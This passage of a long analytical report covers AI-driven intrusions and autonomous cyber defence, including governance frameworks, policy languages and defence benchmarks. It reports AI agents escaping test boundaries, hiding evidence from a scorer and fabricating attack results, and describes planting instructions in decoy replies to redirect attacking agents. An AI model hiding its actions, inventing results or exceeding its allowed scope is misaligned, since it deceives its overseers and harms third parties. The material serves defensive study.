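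In *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), several practitioners agreed with this diagnosis. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security said that defenders can't "layer defensive AI onto a broken foundation". Harry Thomas of Frenos, another security company, thought the warning came late. He worried about the person at a small water utility who gets an alert at 2 a.m. and has to work out what they can disconnect without cutting off the water.

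### Is an AI attacker really different?

The best evidence for CISA's position is that the attacks looked ordinary. In the 2025 campaign, the attackers relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools. The security company Elastic called the path through Hugging Face "familiar" and said it already had detection rules for that sort of behaviour. Elastic has an interest in saying so because it sells those rules, but stolen credentials and movement between machines are old problems.

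In the OpenAI case, however, the models also exploited previously unknown flaws, which quick patching can't fix. Narrow permissions and a divided network still help, because they limit what an intruder can do after getting in.

Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) argue in *When AI Agents Attack* that the change is more fundamental, and that security frameworks built around human adversaries and identifiable operators are already under strain. One of their examples is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where about 17,000 people controlled 1.5 million accounts. This is compatible with CISA's statement because an agent can use an old technique and still be much harder to trace to a responsible person, as Hugging Face's experience showed.

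#### Speed

AI attackers act quickly, but their attacks can still take hours or days, so the term "machine speed" can be misleading. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 7,677 actions by the attackers on the busiest day, Saturday 11 July, or one every 11 seconds on average. A skilled person might keep up that pace for a few minutes, but not for 24 hours. The intrusion lasted four and a half days. Claude needed one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness in Anthropic's example, and Cathedral's agents took up to half a day.

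These figures suggest that someone with standing authority has to be available at all times, though not that defenders must make every decision in milliseconds. About two-thirds of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face case fell on the Saturday and Sunday. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

#### Parallel attempts

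The number of simultaneous attempts is a bigger change than the speed of each one. After one of OpenAI's agents found a way to extract files from Hugging Face, hundreds of others were using it within hours. Removing one agent or ending one session achieves little against such a group. The defender has to close the route they share and revoke every credential the agents might have copied.

Parallel attacks can also require a faster response than the safety limits on automatic action allow. Suppose a defence agent may isolate at most five laptops in ten minutes, and intruders have taken over forty. The limit stops the agent after five, even though it would be right to isolate the other 35, and the on-call responder has to decide about those. The limit is still better than none, but the responder needs a way to approve a group of isolations at once after checking a few examples.

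More attacks would also make each alert more likely to be real. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 2% of the alerts at Axelsson's small site were real. If malicious events rose tenfold, about 17% of alerts would be real. More alerts would then pass the same threshold for acting without a person.

#### Persistence

Agents with a fixed task and a large computing budget may keep attacking a well-defended target when a human attacker might move on to an easier one. In the OpenAI case, the hardest 22% of the benchmark's tasks made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI found that its agents behaved worst when they had a great deal of time to work on a task that might be impossible.

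The main consequence for defenders is that temporary measures may be less effective against agents. An hour-long block may be enough to discourage a person, but an agent can try again as soon as the block ends, without extra effort from anyone.

Persistent AI attackers don't always succeed. Csernatoni and Pawlak cite the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model was the first to complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion, but it struggled against a hardened network with active defenders. Stronger models have appeared since, so that result may be out of date.

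#### Invented findings

In the 2025 campaign, Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery. The attackers had to check everything, which used up some of the time automation had saved. Anthropic described these false results as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but they didn't prevent the one on Hugging Face eight months later.

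Defenders can't count on attackers continuing to make such errors, but they should remember them when an attacker makes demands. An extortion message that lists stolen files may come from an agent that never opened them. A company with reliable records of what left its network can check the list before it pays the attacker or alarms its customers.

#### Legal threats

The threat of prosecution can deter a person but is unlikely to deter an AI agent, which has no liberty or money to lose, so the law has to influence whoever runs the agent. State-sponsored attackers abroad have little to fear from the victim's courts. In a control incident, nobody decided to attack, so the threat of punishment could not have deterred the attack. The law could still make operators more careful about containment.

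OpenAI's agents worked hard to hide evidence that would have led the scorer to reject their answers, but they didn't respond to the prospect of anyone else catching them. Defenders should expect an agent to conceal its actions if detection would stop it from completing its task, even if nobody told it to. This is another reason to keep logs where an intruder can't change them.

A plain notice might work better than a threat in some cases. The models that went outside Anthropic's tests mistook real companies for part of an exercise, so a clear statement that a system was live and outside the test might have stopped them. A notice would probably have no effect on models whose refusals had been reduced.

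### Decoys and planted text

Defenders can use prompt injection too, because an attacking agent has to read whatever the target's machines send back. In 2024, Reworr and Volkov tried this with an "LLM agent honeypot", a decoy server that invited attacks from the internet. They added text that a language model might obey but a simple script would ignore. They also timed the replies, since a person would reply more slowly than a language model. In about three months, the server recorded just over 8.1 million hacking attempts, and eight of them looked like the work of AI agents.

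That was one attempt in a million, so AI attackers were evidently rare on that server. But the method could miss any agent that recognised or ignored the trick, so the true number may have been higher. The figure is also weak evidence about late 2026, when CISA was responding to many incidents.

Mantis, which Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese presented in the same year, sets up decoy services that look easy to break into. When an agent attacks one, the decoy's replies contain planted instructions for the agent's model. These either keep the agent busy with pointless work or lead it to give the defender access to the attacker's machine. Mantis succeeded more than 95% of the time in the researchers' experiments.

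Defenders can waste an attacking agent's time on their own networks without special permission. Taking over the attacker's machine is hacking back, and the machine might belong to a company like OpenAI that has lost control of a test.

The 95% figure comes from models available in 2024, and later work suggests that newer models are harder to control with planted instructions. In the 2025 experiment on operations agents, open attempts to redirect the agent failed, while plausible false explanations usually worked. Those agents belonged to defenders and worked in a different setting, so the result may not apply exactly to attackers' agents. It still suggests that believable false information will remain an effective defence for longer than planted instructions.

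A fake password, for example, contains no instruction for a model to recognise, and the attacking agent has to try it to learn whether it works. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so a login attempt with it is much stronger evidence of an attack than an unusual login time. Such an attempt is therefore a suitable trigger for automatic containment.

Decoys do less to slow a large group of agents. If one of 700 spends a day on a fake server, the other 699 carry on, and the first may warn them. Attackers can also leave false trails. Hugging Face's investigators had to separate real damage from the attackers' decoy activity, and a defence system that reacted to every trail would have wasted its limited number of actions.

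### When the agent belongs to a customer

An AI agent that defenders detect may be working for a legitimate user rather than an attacker. Suppose a company's customer asks an AI assistant to collect three years of invoices. The assistant signs in to the customer portal at 3 a.m., requests hundreds of pages in two minutes and retries the ones that fail. CISA tells defenders to look for high-volume bursts of activity like this.

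Even a perfect agent detector wouldn't help much here. If 10,000 agents use the portal each day and ten are hostile, the detector would flag all 10,000, including the 9,990 working for customers, and blocking them all would do more damage than most attackers could.

An agent's actions are better evidence of whether it is an attacker. An assistant that collects invoices has no reason to switch off a security tool or log in as someone else. Decoys can help to distinguish intruders from innocent assistants, provided they are in places that only an intruder would reach. A thorough but innocent assistant may well open a fake admin page that is linked from the portal's home page. Planted instructions are riskier still, because an innocent agent might follow them. A Mantis-style counterattack on a customer's assistant would amount to hacking the customer.

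Authentication can establish whom an agent works for. If the assistant has its own credential, tied to the customer's account and limited to reading invoices, the portal can allow the burst of invoice requests and refuse everything else. But many honest agents still sign in with their owner's password, so a missing credential is weak evidence of hostility, and an agent with a valid credential may still be hostile.

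With so much uncertainty, the first response should be easy to undo. Suppose that slowing an agent and locking the customer's account would each prevent a £1,000 loss if the agent was hostile. If wrongly slowing a customer costs £10 and wrongly locking the account costs £4,000, the cost rule justifies slowing the agent once the chance of an attack passes about 1%, but locking the account only above 80%. The portal can therefore slow a suspicious agent on little evidence, then ask the account's owner to confirm the request before doing anything harsher.

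Authorised testers are harder to deal with, because their agents do what an attacker's would. Cathedral had permission to probe Anthropic's systems, and the two companies still disagree about whether it stayed within the rules. The "red" agents in Britain's Cyber Shield plan would raise the same problem. Before testing starts, a defence system needs a list of the keys the testers' agents will use, the systems they may test, the times they may test them, and whom to call if something goes wrong. The defence system should still contain a tester's agent that goes outside those limits, because an intruder using a stolen key would look like a tester.

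## Writing requirements that can be checked

A defence system can check a tester's agent against a list of keys, systems and hours, but it can't check its own actions against an instruction such as "act only when safe", which doesn't specify what counts as safe, for which machine or at what time. Somebody has to replace the instruction with conditions that the system can test before it acts and an auditor can test again afterwards. For example, the system may not isolate a finance laptop in the two days before payday. The system checks the date against the payroll calendar before acting, and an auditor can later check the log against the same calendar.

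In October, *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) proposed a framework of such conditions. It borrows the operational design domain (ODD) from self-driving cars, where the term means the set of conditions in which a car may drive itself, for example only on motorways, in dry weather and below a certain speed. *SecODD* sets similar limits for a defence system and adds requirements for human intervention, recovery and evidence.

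### The permitted set

Kang and colleagues write the permitted set as

ODD ⊆ A × T × D × P

where A stands for kinds of asset, T for times, D for levels of data sensitivity and P for defensive responses. Each member of the set combines all four, such as isolating a test server that holds public data during supervised hours. An organisation can therefore allow the isolation of laptops at any hour but of servers only while staff are present, which four separate lists couldn't express.

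The paper gives an example for a company's SOC.

| Dimension | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Machines outside live service; sandboxed identities | Live identity roles; customer-facing services |
| Times | Supervised normal operation; approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migrations, software releases and change freezes |
| Data | Public, internal and low-sensitivity data | Sensitive personal data; trade secrets |
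| Responses | Observing, alerting, throttling, isolating one machine | Revoking credentials across the organisation; changing policies that affect other customers of a shared service |

Some of these prohibitions allow exceptions. Two people can jointly approve action against a forbidden asset, and sessions that touch sensitive data need explicit permission in advance. If information about planned changes is missing or out of date, the system may only give advice. This is probably the most useful rule, because software that never checks the age of its change calendar will treat last month's copy as current.

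The four dimensions don't limit how many actions the system takes. An agent could isolate a thousand permitted laptops, one after another, without leaving the set. Kang and colleagues list the lack of a cap on damage among the faults in one of their own examples, but their definition doesn't provide for one. An organisation using SecODD would have to add its own limits on the rate and number of actions.

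### Control states and human override

At any moment the system is in one of four control states, three of which carry a tier of obligations.

| Control state | What the system may do | Tier and obligations |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Propose actions for a person to approve | Tier 1: ordinary AI governance |
| Reversible automated | Act alone if it can undo the action within a set time | Tier 2: risk assessment, override, logging, rollback and safety updates |
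| High-impact automated | Take consequential actions that someone authorised in advance, with human review afterwards | Tier 3: all seven evidence conditions below, plus formal authorisation, independent validation and financial responsibility |
| Halt | Almost nothing, with its authority cut to a minimum | None of its own |

Alarms, human overrides and failed checks on updates can move the system between states. The tier depends on what the system may do, so a vendor can't reduce its obligations by calling a product experimental. A vendor also must not advertise a tier 1 product as "full autonomy".

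SecODD turns human oversight into a number, the intervention probability:

P_int(s, t) = the probability that a qualified person can override the system within the time limit, given control state s and time t

Kang and colleagues would estimate it from records of how quickly people acknowledged alerts, whether the override channels worked and who was on call. The estimate can vary greatly with the time t. Suppose that responders met a five-minute limit in 396 of 400 daytime drills but only 30 of 40 night drills. They met it 97% of the time overall, but only 75% of the time at night. An organisation might reasonably let its system isolate servers by day and only advise at night, or pay for a better night shift.

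The number's usefulness depends on the time limit, because an override within five minutes does not help if the agent has already wiped a disk.

### Four requirements and seven conditions

Kang and colleagues attach measures to four engineering requirements, so that an auditor can give each a pass or a fail.

| Requirement | What an auditor measures |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident logging | The share of required records available after an incident; whether the chain of records is unbroken and the timestamps valid |
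| Human control | The time within which 95% of overrides happen; a score for whether overrides work; two approvals for tier 3 actions |
| Rollback and recovery | The share of rehearsals that succeed; the time from starting a rollback to reaching a safe state |
| Safe halt | Whether operators can stop the system through two independent channels; how far its authority then shrinks |

If a rollback rehearsal fails or takes too long, the system loses its tier 2 or tier 3 authority until it passes another test. This is an advantage over a policy document that only asks for regular rehearsals.

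The paper also sets seven evidence conditions, which together make up what it calls the Mitigation Safe Harbor. A deployment qualifies only if it meets all of them:

- a dated version of the permitted set, with a list of forbidden actions
- advance authorisation of high-impact actions, with human review inside the time limit
- independent evaluation, including simulated attacks and a period in shadow mode, when the system records its intended actions without executing them
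- tamper-evident logs of inputs, software versions, confidence scores, commands and overrides
- safety-critical updates installed by the vendor's deadline
- several override channels, with regular rehearsals of override and rollback
- incident reports to the responsible registry at 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days

The conditions organise the evidence that an organisation took due care but, despite their name, give no legal immunity. The condition on updates could conflict with releasing them in stages, so a sensible deadline would leave time for a staged release.

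### The migration that looked like ransomware

In the paper's main example, a tier 2 agent detects a critical server renaming files in bulk, which is typical of ransomware. The agent isolates the server, ends its sessions and freezes the account that its software runs under. In fact, staff are carrying out an approved file migration, and the isolation takes down a service that customers use.

An auditor then finds that the action passes three of the four checks, because the records are complete, a person could have intervened in time and the rollback worked. It fails the check on the permitted set because the organisation had never entered the migration in it. Kang and colleagues hold the organisation mainly responsible, for not connecting its change calendar to the agent, and the supplier partly responsible, for inadequate testing. They recommend switching the agent to advisory mode whenever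 information about changes is missing, requiring two independent signs of ransomware before containment, and suspending the agent's authority if it keeps making the same mistake on the same class of critical machine.

They also combine the findings in a score for how far the deploying organisation should answer for an action:

L = α × (1 if the action was outside the permitted set) + β × (1 − P_int) + γ × (1 if an evidence condition failed)

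The weights α, β and γ are a policy choice, and L doesn't convert into damages. In the migration case, most of the score comes from the first term.

An auditor with the change record can easily see that the isolation was outside the permitted set, but the agent didn't have that record. A check before the action would probably have classed the hour as normal operation and allowed the isolation. The same rule can therefore work well in an audit but fail to prevent the harm.

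The tiers are also harder to apply than they look. Kang and colleagues, who defined the tiers, give freezing a critical system's software account as an example of a high-impact action, yet they treat the migration case, which includes such a freeze, as reversible and tier 2. People who have to follow the definitions will also place the same action in different tiers.

SecODD's evaluation is analytic and did not measure any deployed system. The passes and fails follow from each scenario's assumptions, and thresholds such as having 95% of the required records are defaults that each operator can change.

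### One rule as a command and as a playbook step

SecODD doesn't prescribe a format for the actions themselves, but public standards for that already exist. An example of such an action is the rule "Isolate the laptop for an hour, unless payroll is running, in which case ask the on-call responder."

OASIS, an international standards body, approved version 1.0 of OpenC2 in 2019. OpenC2 is a language in which one security product can command another. Each command needs an action and a target. There are 20 actions, including "deny", "contain", "restore" and "cancel", and nobody may add to the list. With a simplified name for the laptop, the first half of the rule becomes:

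```
{
  "action": "contain",
  "target": { "device": { "device_id": "finance-laptop-07" } },
  "args": { "duration": 3600000 }
}
```

The duration is in milliseconds, so this isolation ends after an hour. If the sender gives no start time, stop time or duration, the command takes effect immediately and never expires. An organisation that wants every containment to expire must therefore itself make the duration compulsory.

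The second half of the rule is missing because an OpenC2 command cannot express an "unless" condition. The standard assumes that someone has already detected the event, decided to act and authorised the sender. The 2024 draft of version 2.0 adds a digital signature field, and OASIS recommends signing messages unless something else protects them.

The condition can go in a playbook. OASIS's *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0*, from November 2023, defines a format in which steps can branch, wait, time out or hand over to a person. With shortened identifiers, the whole rule starts like this:

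```
{
  "type": "if-condition",
  "condition": "__payroll_running__:value == 'no'",
  "on_true": "action--isolate-for-one-hour",
  "on_false": "action--ask-responder"
}
```

The "isolate" step can contain the OpenC2 command above. It can also have a timeout and name another step to run on failure, such as calling the SOC. The "ask" step is a manual command addressed to a person.

The wording of the condition matters. If nobody has recorded whether payroll is running, the value isn't "no", so the playbook should prompt the responder. If the rule were "if payroll is running, prompt the responder, otherwise isolate", the same blank would lead to isolation. Both versions express the sentence correctly and differ only when information is missing, which is when the clerk most needs protection.

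A CACAO playbook can have an expiry date. Its creator can revoke the playbook, and can sign it so that a recipient can detect any later change. A second organisation can countersign it. According to OASIS, the signature scheme is now an international standard, X.590.

A playbook with a valid signature may still not suit the network it runs on. OASIS expects most shared playbooks to need changes before another organisation can use them, and an organisation that changes one has to issue it as a new playbook under its own name. The standard also lets each product determine whether a step has succeeded, so two products could run the same signed playbook and report different results for whether a laptop was isolated.

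### Checking every request

A playbook controls only the actions written into it, but an AI agent may propose others. Organisations can write their limits in a policy language, a notation for rules that a separate program applies to each request before any action is taken.

Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services, is a common choice. It refuses any request that no rule permits. One rule could permit the isolation agent to isolate staff laptops, and another could forbid it from isolating finance laptops while payroll is running. Amazon also publishes Cedar Analysis, a set of tools for verifying such policies. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), a paper on enforcing policy outside the agent, cites these tools.

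Checking a limit such as five isolations in ten minutes requires a record of earlier actions. *LEANGUARD* (2026) keeps a journal of events, and its rules can permit, require or forbid an action for a period of time. It accepts only trusted evidence, which excludes text in the agent's tool output. *Sapien* (2026) describes whole sequences of permitted actions, so a policy could require the agent to look up a laptop's owner before isolating it. *Agentao* (2026) permits each request, refuses it or refers it to a person, and it runs some safety checks before the ordinary rules so that a broad permission can't override them.

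The agent's tools affect how exact a rule can be. *Tether* (2026) compares policies that forbid an agent from uploading a copy of a sensitive file. If the agent has separate tools for writing and copying files, the rule can refer to copying directly. With a general command line, the policy can check only strings of text, so it can only approximate the same intent. A company would therefore do better to give its defence agent a tool that isolates one laptop than a general command line.

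*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) tested this kind of boundary on defence agents. Each agent has a manifest, a file that lists the actions the agent may request and the form its report must take. The agent investigates with a language model, but a simpler program checks the report and carries out the action. In 18 trials of a simulated ransomware attack, 13 reports passed the check and led to a network block that contained the attack. Four reports failed because they were in the wrong form, and in the remaining trial the agent decided not to act.

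The enforcement results are encouraging, but the main danger remains untested. Barbieri and colleagues didn't measure false positives in normal operation or test prompt injection. They argue correctly that a deceived agent could still request only the actions in its manifest, but those actions may include blocking the wrong address. The program also acted without checking that the target appeared in the agent's telemetry, though the researchers checked this afterwards. A strict boundary also leaves the attacker connected when it rejects a report, as it did with the four badly formed ones.

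### Translating written policy

Most organisations already have policies in ordinary language, and a language model can translate them into rules. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) found that such translations aren't safe to enforce without checks. The paper mainly covers customer-service agents, but the same translation errors would be just as easy to make in cyber defence.

One policy required the agent to authenticate the user before any action. The model translated it into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had been authenticated, including the two tools that authenticate users, so no user could ever be authenticated. A defence policy to "confirm that the sensor is working before taking any action" could block the sensor check in the same way. Another translated rule required the user's approval even to look up a flight's status.

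Yu and colleagues catch many of these faults with simple automatic checks, which repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% for a shop. They also replay the finished rules over recordings of earlier work, which during development exposed a rule that refused 95.9% of the relevant calls in tasks the agent had completed successfully. With the checked rules in force, the share of the agent's changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop.

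A SOC could use the replay method immediately, by running proposed rules over last year's incidents to see which correct isolations they would have blocked. The results would be of little use for predicting how the rules would handle incidents unlike last year's.

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) translates instructions into Cedar and checks the result for errors of form and contradictory rules. A second language model judges whether the rules match the intended meaning, which is much harder to verify. *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out that a policy that always gives the same answer to the same request can still give the wrong one. It recommends testing policies on scenarios written by people who did not write them, and altering rules to see whether the tests detect the changes.

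### What resists specification

Missing context is the most common problem. Barbieri and colleagues give their agents a separate file of local facts, such as which destinations are normal, which helps as long as someone keeps the file up to date. Rules that block anything unfamiliar can also block legitimate actions. In a banking test, Yu and colleagues let the agent pay only accounts that the user had named or paid before. The rule stopped every payment to the attacker's account, but it also stopped payment of a genuine bill because the account number appeared only on the bill.

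Conflicting goals are harder, because more information doesn't remove the conflict. Suppose a hospital's policy forbids disconnecting the booking system during clinic hours and also requires any theft of patient records to be contained within five minutes. Software can find no contradiction between these rules when no theft is happening. If someone is stealing records from the booking system during clinic hours, the hospital has to break one of the rules, and someone with authority over both has to choose which, preferably beforehand. A policy language that can only permit or forbid actions can't require the agent to contain the theft, so the prohibition applies and the agent can obey every rule in the policy while the theft continues.

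Some conditions also depend on judgement, because nobody can list every message that counts as "threatening a patient's safety". *Sapien* lets a policy use a language model to judge such conditions. This makes the policy more flexible and harder to check, because an auditor can read the model's answer but can't derive it from the rule.

Kang and colleagues' other example is a situation that nobody foresaw. Maintenance puts a server's clock slightly out, so correct time-based login codes start to fail. The agent mistakes the burst of failures for an attack on passwords and revokes credentials across the whole organisation. They would take that power away from the agent, require two approvals for its use, and restrict the agent during maintenance or when clocks disagree. These are good rules, but people tend to write rules like the one about clocks only after an accident.

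### Fixed rules and stated exceptions

A fixed rule applies unchanged even in an emergency. If ransomware reaches a finance laptop the night before payday, the payroll rule still requires a responder to decide what to do, and the files may be lost before anyone answers.

SecODD provides for this with an exception test, written Φ. The system may take action ω in context c if

ω is in the permitted set, or Φ(ω, c) is true

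The system might temporarily be allowed to isolate a live server if there are strong signs of ransomware and a recent integrity check has passed. The paper's audit criteria allow exceptions like this, but its formal definition applies Φ only to actions already in the permitted set, so software built from that definition alone would never grant one.

Exceptions written in advance are better than leaving staff to switch off the controls during an attack, because an auditor can check whether the stated conditions held. But the approved file migration could have met the conditions in this example, because it looked like serious ransomware and passing the integrity check wouldn't have revealed that the change was planned. An attacker who wanted the server offline could also rename files to trigger the exception. A login with a planted password would be a better trigger, although an intruder who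 recognised the decoy could still use it deliberately. An exception therefore needs an expiry time and a limit on how often the system may invoke it.

Exceptions also make a policy harder to test. If Φ depends on three yes-or-no facts, each action has eight contexts to check instead of one. A sensible policy would keep fixed prohibitions on irreversible actions, such as wiping a server, and allow exceptions mainly for reversible containment.

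Φ is still a rule, so it covers only the emergencies its author anticipated. For other emergencies, SecODD's safest provision is the advisory state, which leaves the decision to a person but works only if someone responds in time.

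## Testing a defence system before and after it may act

Even with a precise rule for isolating laptops, an organisation has to run its software and count the mistakes to learn how often it will isolate the wrong one. Mistakes in the most realistic tests do real damage, so testers usually start far from the live network and move closer as the system passes tests.

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
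|---|---|---|
| Simulation, in which a program imitates the network | How the system copes with thousands of attacks | Whether real machines, alerts and users behave like the program |
| Emulated network, with real software on virtual machines | Whether commands work, and what false alarms cost | How the system copes with the organisation's own habits and deadlines |
| Shadow mode, which records intended actions on live data without executing them | How often the system would act wrongly on ordinary days | What would have happened after each action |
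| Limited live authority | The side effects of real actions, and whether staff can undo them | How the system handles a large attack, unless one happens |
| Regular drills | Whether the system, the override and the staff still work | How they would handle attacks that nobody thought to stage |

Almost all the evidence on defenders trained by reinforcement learning comes from simulations and small emulated networks. Rice, Park and Kwasinski say in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) that they know of no such defender in production.

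### How the CAGE challenges work

Most of these defenders have trained in a simulator called the Cyber Operations Research Gym (CybORG). Since 2021 it has hosted the CAGE challenges, public contests run by TTCP, a partnership through which Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States share defence research.

Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, describe the second challenge, held in 2022. The defender protects a factory's network of 13 machines. The attacker starts with full control of one office computer, which the defender can never win back, and tries to reach the server that runs the factory. The defender sees alerts but not which machines the attacker really controls. Each turn it chooses one of 145 actions, which amount to looking for intruders, planting a decoy, removing an intruder who lacks full control of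 a machine, or restoring a machine to a clean state. Each turn then adds to its score:

score = −0.1 × (ordinary machines the attacker controls − 1) − (servers the attacker controls) − (1 if the defender restores a machine) − (10 if the attacker disrupts the factory's server)

A perfect score is zero. The defender loses 0.1 points per turn for each ordinary machine with an intruder on it, and 1 point for restoring a machine, whether that machine is idle or running payroll. Restoring an ordinary machine therefore improves the score only if the intruder would otherwise have stayed for more than ten turns or spread further.

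The organisers ran 16 entries against three scripted attackers. One was programmed with the quickest route to the server, one explored the network methodically, and one did nothing, to test whether the defender could recognise a quiet network. The most successful method was hierarchical: the designers trained a separate specialist against each kind of attacker, and a selector predicted which attacker was present and handed control to the matching specialist. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) reports that the winner of the first challenge had used the same method.

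The fourth challenge, from 2024, comes closer to an organisation's real priorities. TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* describes five defenders, each protecting part of a network whose size changes between runs. Simulated users work on every machine and occasionally set off false alerts. The defenders lose points when users can't work, and the penalty depends on timing. In one military zone, they normally lose one point for a failed task, but ten while that zone's mission is under way. A payroll office could similarly raise the penalty for isolating machines just before payday.

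King, Bowman and Huang (2025), in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, report that their entry was the best of the learned agents in a competition but came fifth, behind agents that followed hand-written rules.

### What a score can hide

Rice and colleagues audited the fourth challenge by rerunning KEEP and H-MARL Expert, two learned defenders with public code. They closely reproduced both published scores (about −191 and −131) and showed that the scores partly measure things other than defence.

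Restoring a machine takes five turns, and if an agent receives a new order while it is busy, CybORG discards the order without an error message. If the discarded order was to restore a machine, the simulator still deducts the point for restoring. Both defenders contain code that avoids this. Switching that code off in H-MARL Expert more than doubled its losses, although it carried out exactly the same actions. The penalty for restoring isn't in the contest's published penalty tables, yet it makes up 41% of KEEP's losses.

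Discarded orders can also mislead anyone who tests human control. Rice and colleagues wrote a simple program to play the supervisor and order extra restorations. When the program ignored whether agents were busy, only 61% of its orders to KEEP and 36% of its orders to H-MARL Expert took effect. They at first concluded that H-MARL Expert was harder to direct, but most of the difference disappeared once the program waited for an idle agent before giving an order. A human operator's order to release a laptop could be lost in the same way, so a test of the override should include orders to a busy agent.

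Chance also affects scores. Two identical copies of KEEP can differ by nearly 15 points on the same 100 simulated attacks, because the defender makes some of its choices at random. The gap between the top two entries on the contest's leaderboard is smaller, at 4.65 points.

In *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) collected advice from a workshop of 25 specialists. They argue that an average score measures only how well an agent has learned to earn that score. They advise testers to also record which machines the attacker reached and where the defender acted, and to repeat the training several times. They also warn against "magic" observations that no real sensor could provide, such as a direct signal from the simulator that a machine is compromised.

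### Unfamiliar attackers and networks

In the fourth challenge, Rice and colleagues replaced the standard attacker with one that used the same techniques but took control of machines faster and spent more of its time doing damage. KEEP's average loss rose from 187 points to 1,116, and H-MARL Expert's from 136 to 843. Some of that increase would have happened with any defender, because the new attacker was more harmful as well as unfamiliar.

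King and colleagues ran a cleaner test by weakening the two active attackers from the second challenge, giving each a 50% chance of doing nothing on any turn. The score of the contest's top agent became up to 1,982% worse, even though the weaker attackers should have been easier to defend against. The agent's selector misclassified the slowed explorer as the attacker that knew the quickest route, and so activated the wrong specialist.

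Changes to the network can be just as damaging, even when they are trivial. One of King and colleagues' own agents treated the network as a fixed list of machines. When they shuffled the list, which changed only the numbering, the agent's average score fell to about −1,951, close to the roughly −1,999 that an agent earns by choosing actions at random. Their better agents treat the network as a graph, meaning a set of machines and the connections between them. Shuffling changed those agents' scores by less than 2%, but they still had difficulty when the network had eight extra computers.

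Other researchers are working on the same weakness. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman, 2025) adapts existing agents to networks of different sizes without retraining, and *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) provides a generator of varied test networks. The graph results suggest that better design can solve the numbering problem, but it's much less clear that it can prepare an agent for attackers nobody has modelled.

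### A test with real software and simulated users

Moving an agent from a simulator to a real system is hard. Hicks and colleagues cite a British defence programme that did this with some success, but only after considerable engineering.

The most informative emulated test so far is a Swedish study, *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026). The test network had 37 virtual machines with ordinary Windows and Linux software, real monitoring tools and simulated staff who sent emails and opened files. In each of 134 episodes, an automated attacker had two hours to break in. The defender could shut a machine down or cut it off from other parts of the network. The scoring penalised the defender both for machines the attacker took over and for machines the defender disabled.

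The table gives the average total cost with simulated staff present, so lower is better. One attacker roamed widely, and the other headed for the payroll server.

| Defender | Roaming attacker | Direct attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,875 | 2,883 |
| Fixed rule that reacts to every alert | 12,157 | 9,525 |
| Learned agent | 14,270 | 13,205 |
| Learned agent that met false alerts in training | 8,597 | 5,812 |
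| People with experience of log analysis | 2,875 | 2,956 |

Against the direct attacker, every automated defender led to greater total losses than having no defender, while human defenders led to about the same losses as having none. The plain learned agent had the worst total, although it limited the damage done by the attacker better than any other defender, so a test that measured only that damage would have ranked it first.

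False alarms caused most of the harm. The better learned agent's penalty against the direct attacker was 5,812 with simulated staff on the network and 3,214 without them. The agent had trained with a false-alert rate of 1%, but the measured rate on the emulated network was about 3.3% when staff were active. Testing it on a network without staff would therefore have made it look far safer than it was.

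These results are only limited evidence against automation in general, because only five people took part and the scoring penalised disabled machines heavily. Based on the figures behind the table, the better learned agent would have been worth running against the direct attacker only if the attacker's damage had counted about 3.4 times as much. The defenders also had no command to reconnect a machine, so each mistake lasted until the end of the episode. An agent that could undo its mistakes might have done much better.

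### Language models on incident response

Tests of language models have the same problem with restraint, and several of them barely measure it.

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models on 40 simulated incidents each. The models read logs, alerts and emails, some of which contained planted instructions, and could isolate a machine, block a domain or reset a user's account. Whenever a model acted, it identified the real threat correctly, but it often acted against harmless targets as well.

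| Model | Average score | Incidents with at least one wrong containment |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 3.45 | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.07 | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 | 2.61 | 57.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.37 | 45% |

The most restrained model came last because of how the test is scored. A correct containment earns one point, a wrong one loses half a point up to a limit, and failing to contain the attack loses nothing. A model therefore gains points on average from any containment with more than a one-in-three chance of being right, and once it reaches the limit, further wrong containments lose no more points. Barnes acknowledges that the total score is not a sufficient guide to deployment. These models are about a year old, so the problem with the scoring will probably stay relevant for longer than the particular percentages.

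*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test that gives no negative marks. It gave 23 models disk copies of ten compromised cloud machines and the alerts from a security product. The models wrote reports and a repair plan, and three of them graded all the results against 280 checkpoints. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the three graders, scored highest, with 79.0% for finding problems and 65.7% for planning repairs. No model fully solved any of the ten cases. The models usually found what the alerts pointed to but missed changes that had raised no alert. Their plans often removed the visible malware but did not replace the stolen credentials.

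*SecRespond* scores plans on whether their repairs are correct and complete, without carrying them out on a live machine. A plan that also shut down a healthy database would not directly lose marks, although one of the 52 graded skills is assessing the effect on the business. The results are therefore good evidence of how well a model investigates, but weak evidence about whether it should have the authority to act.

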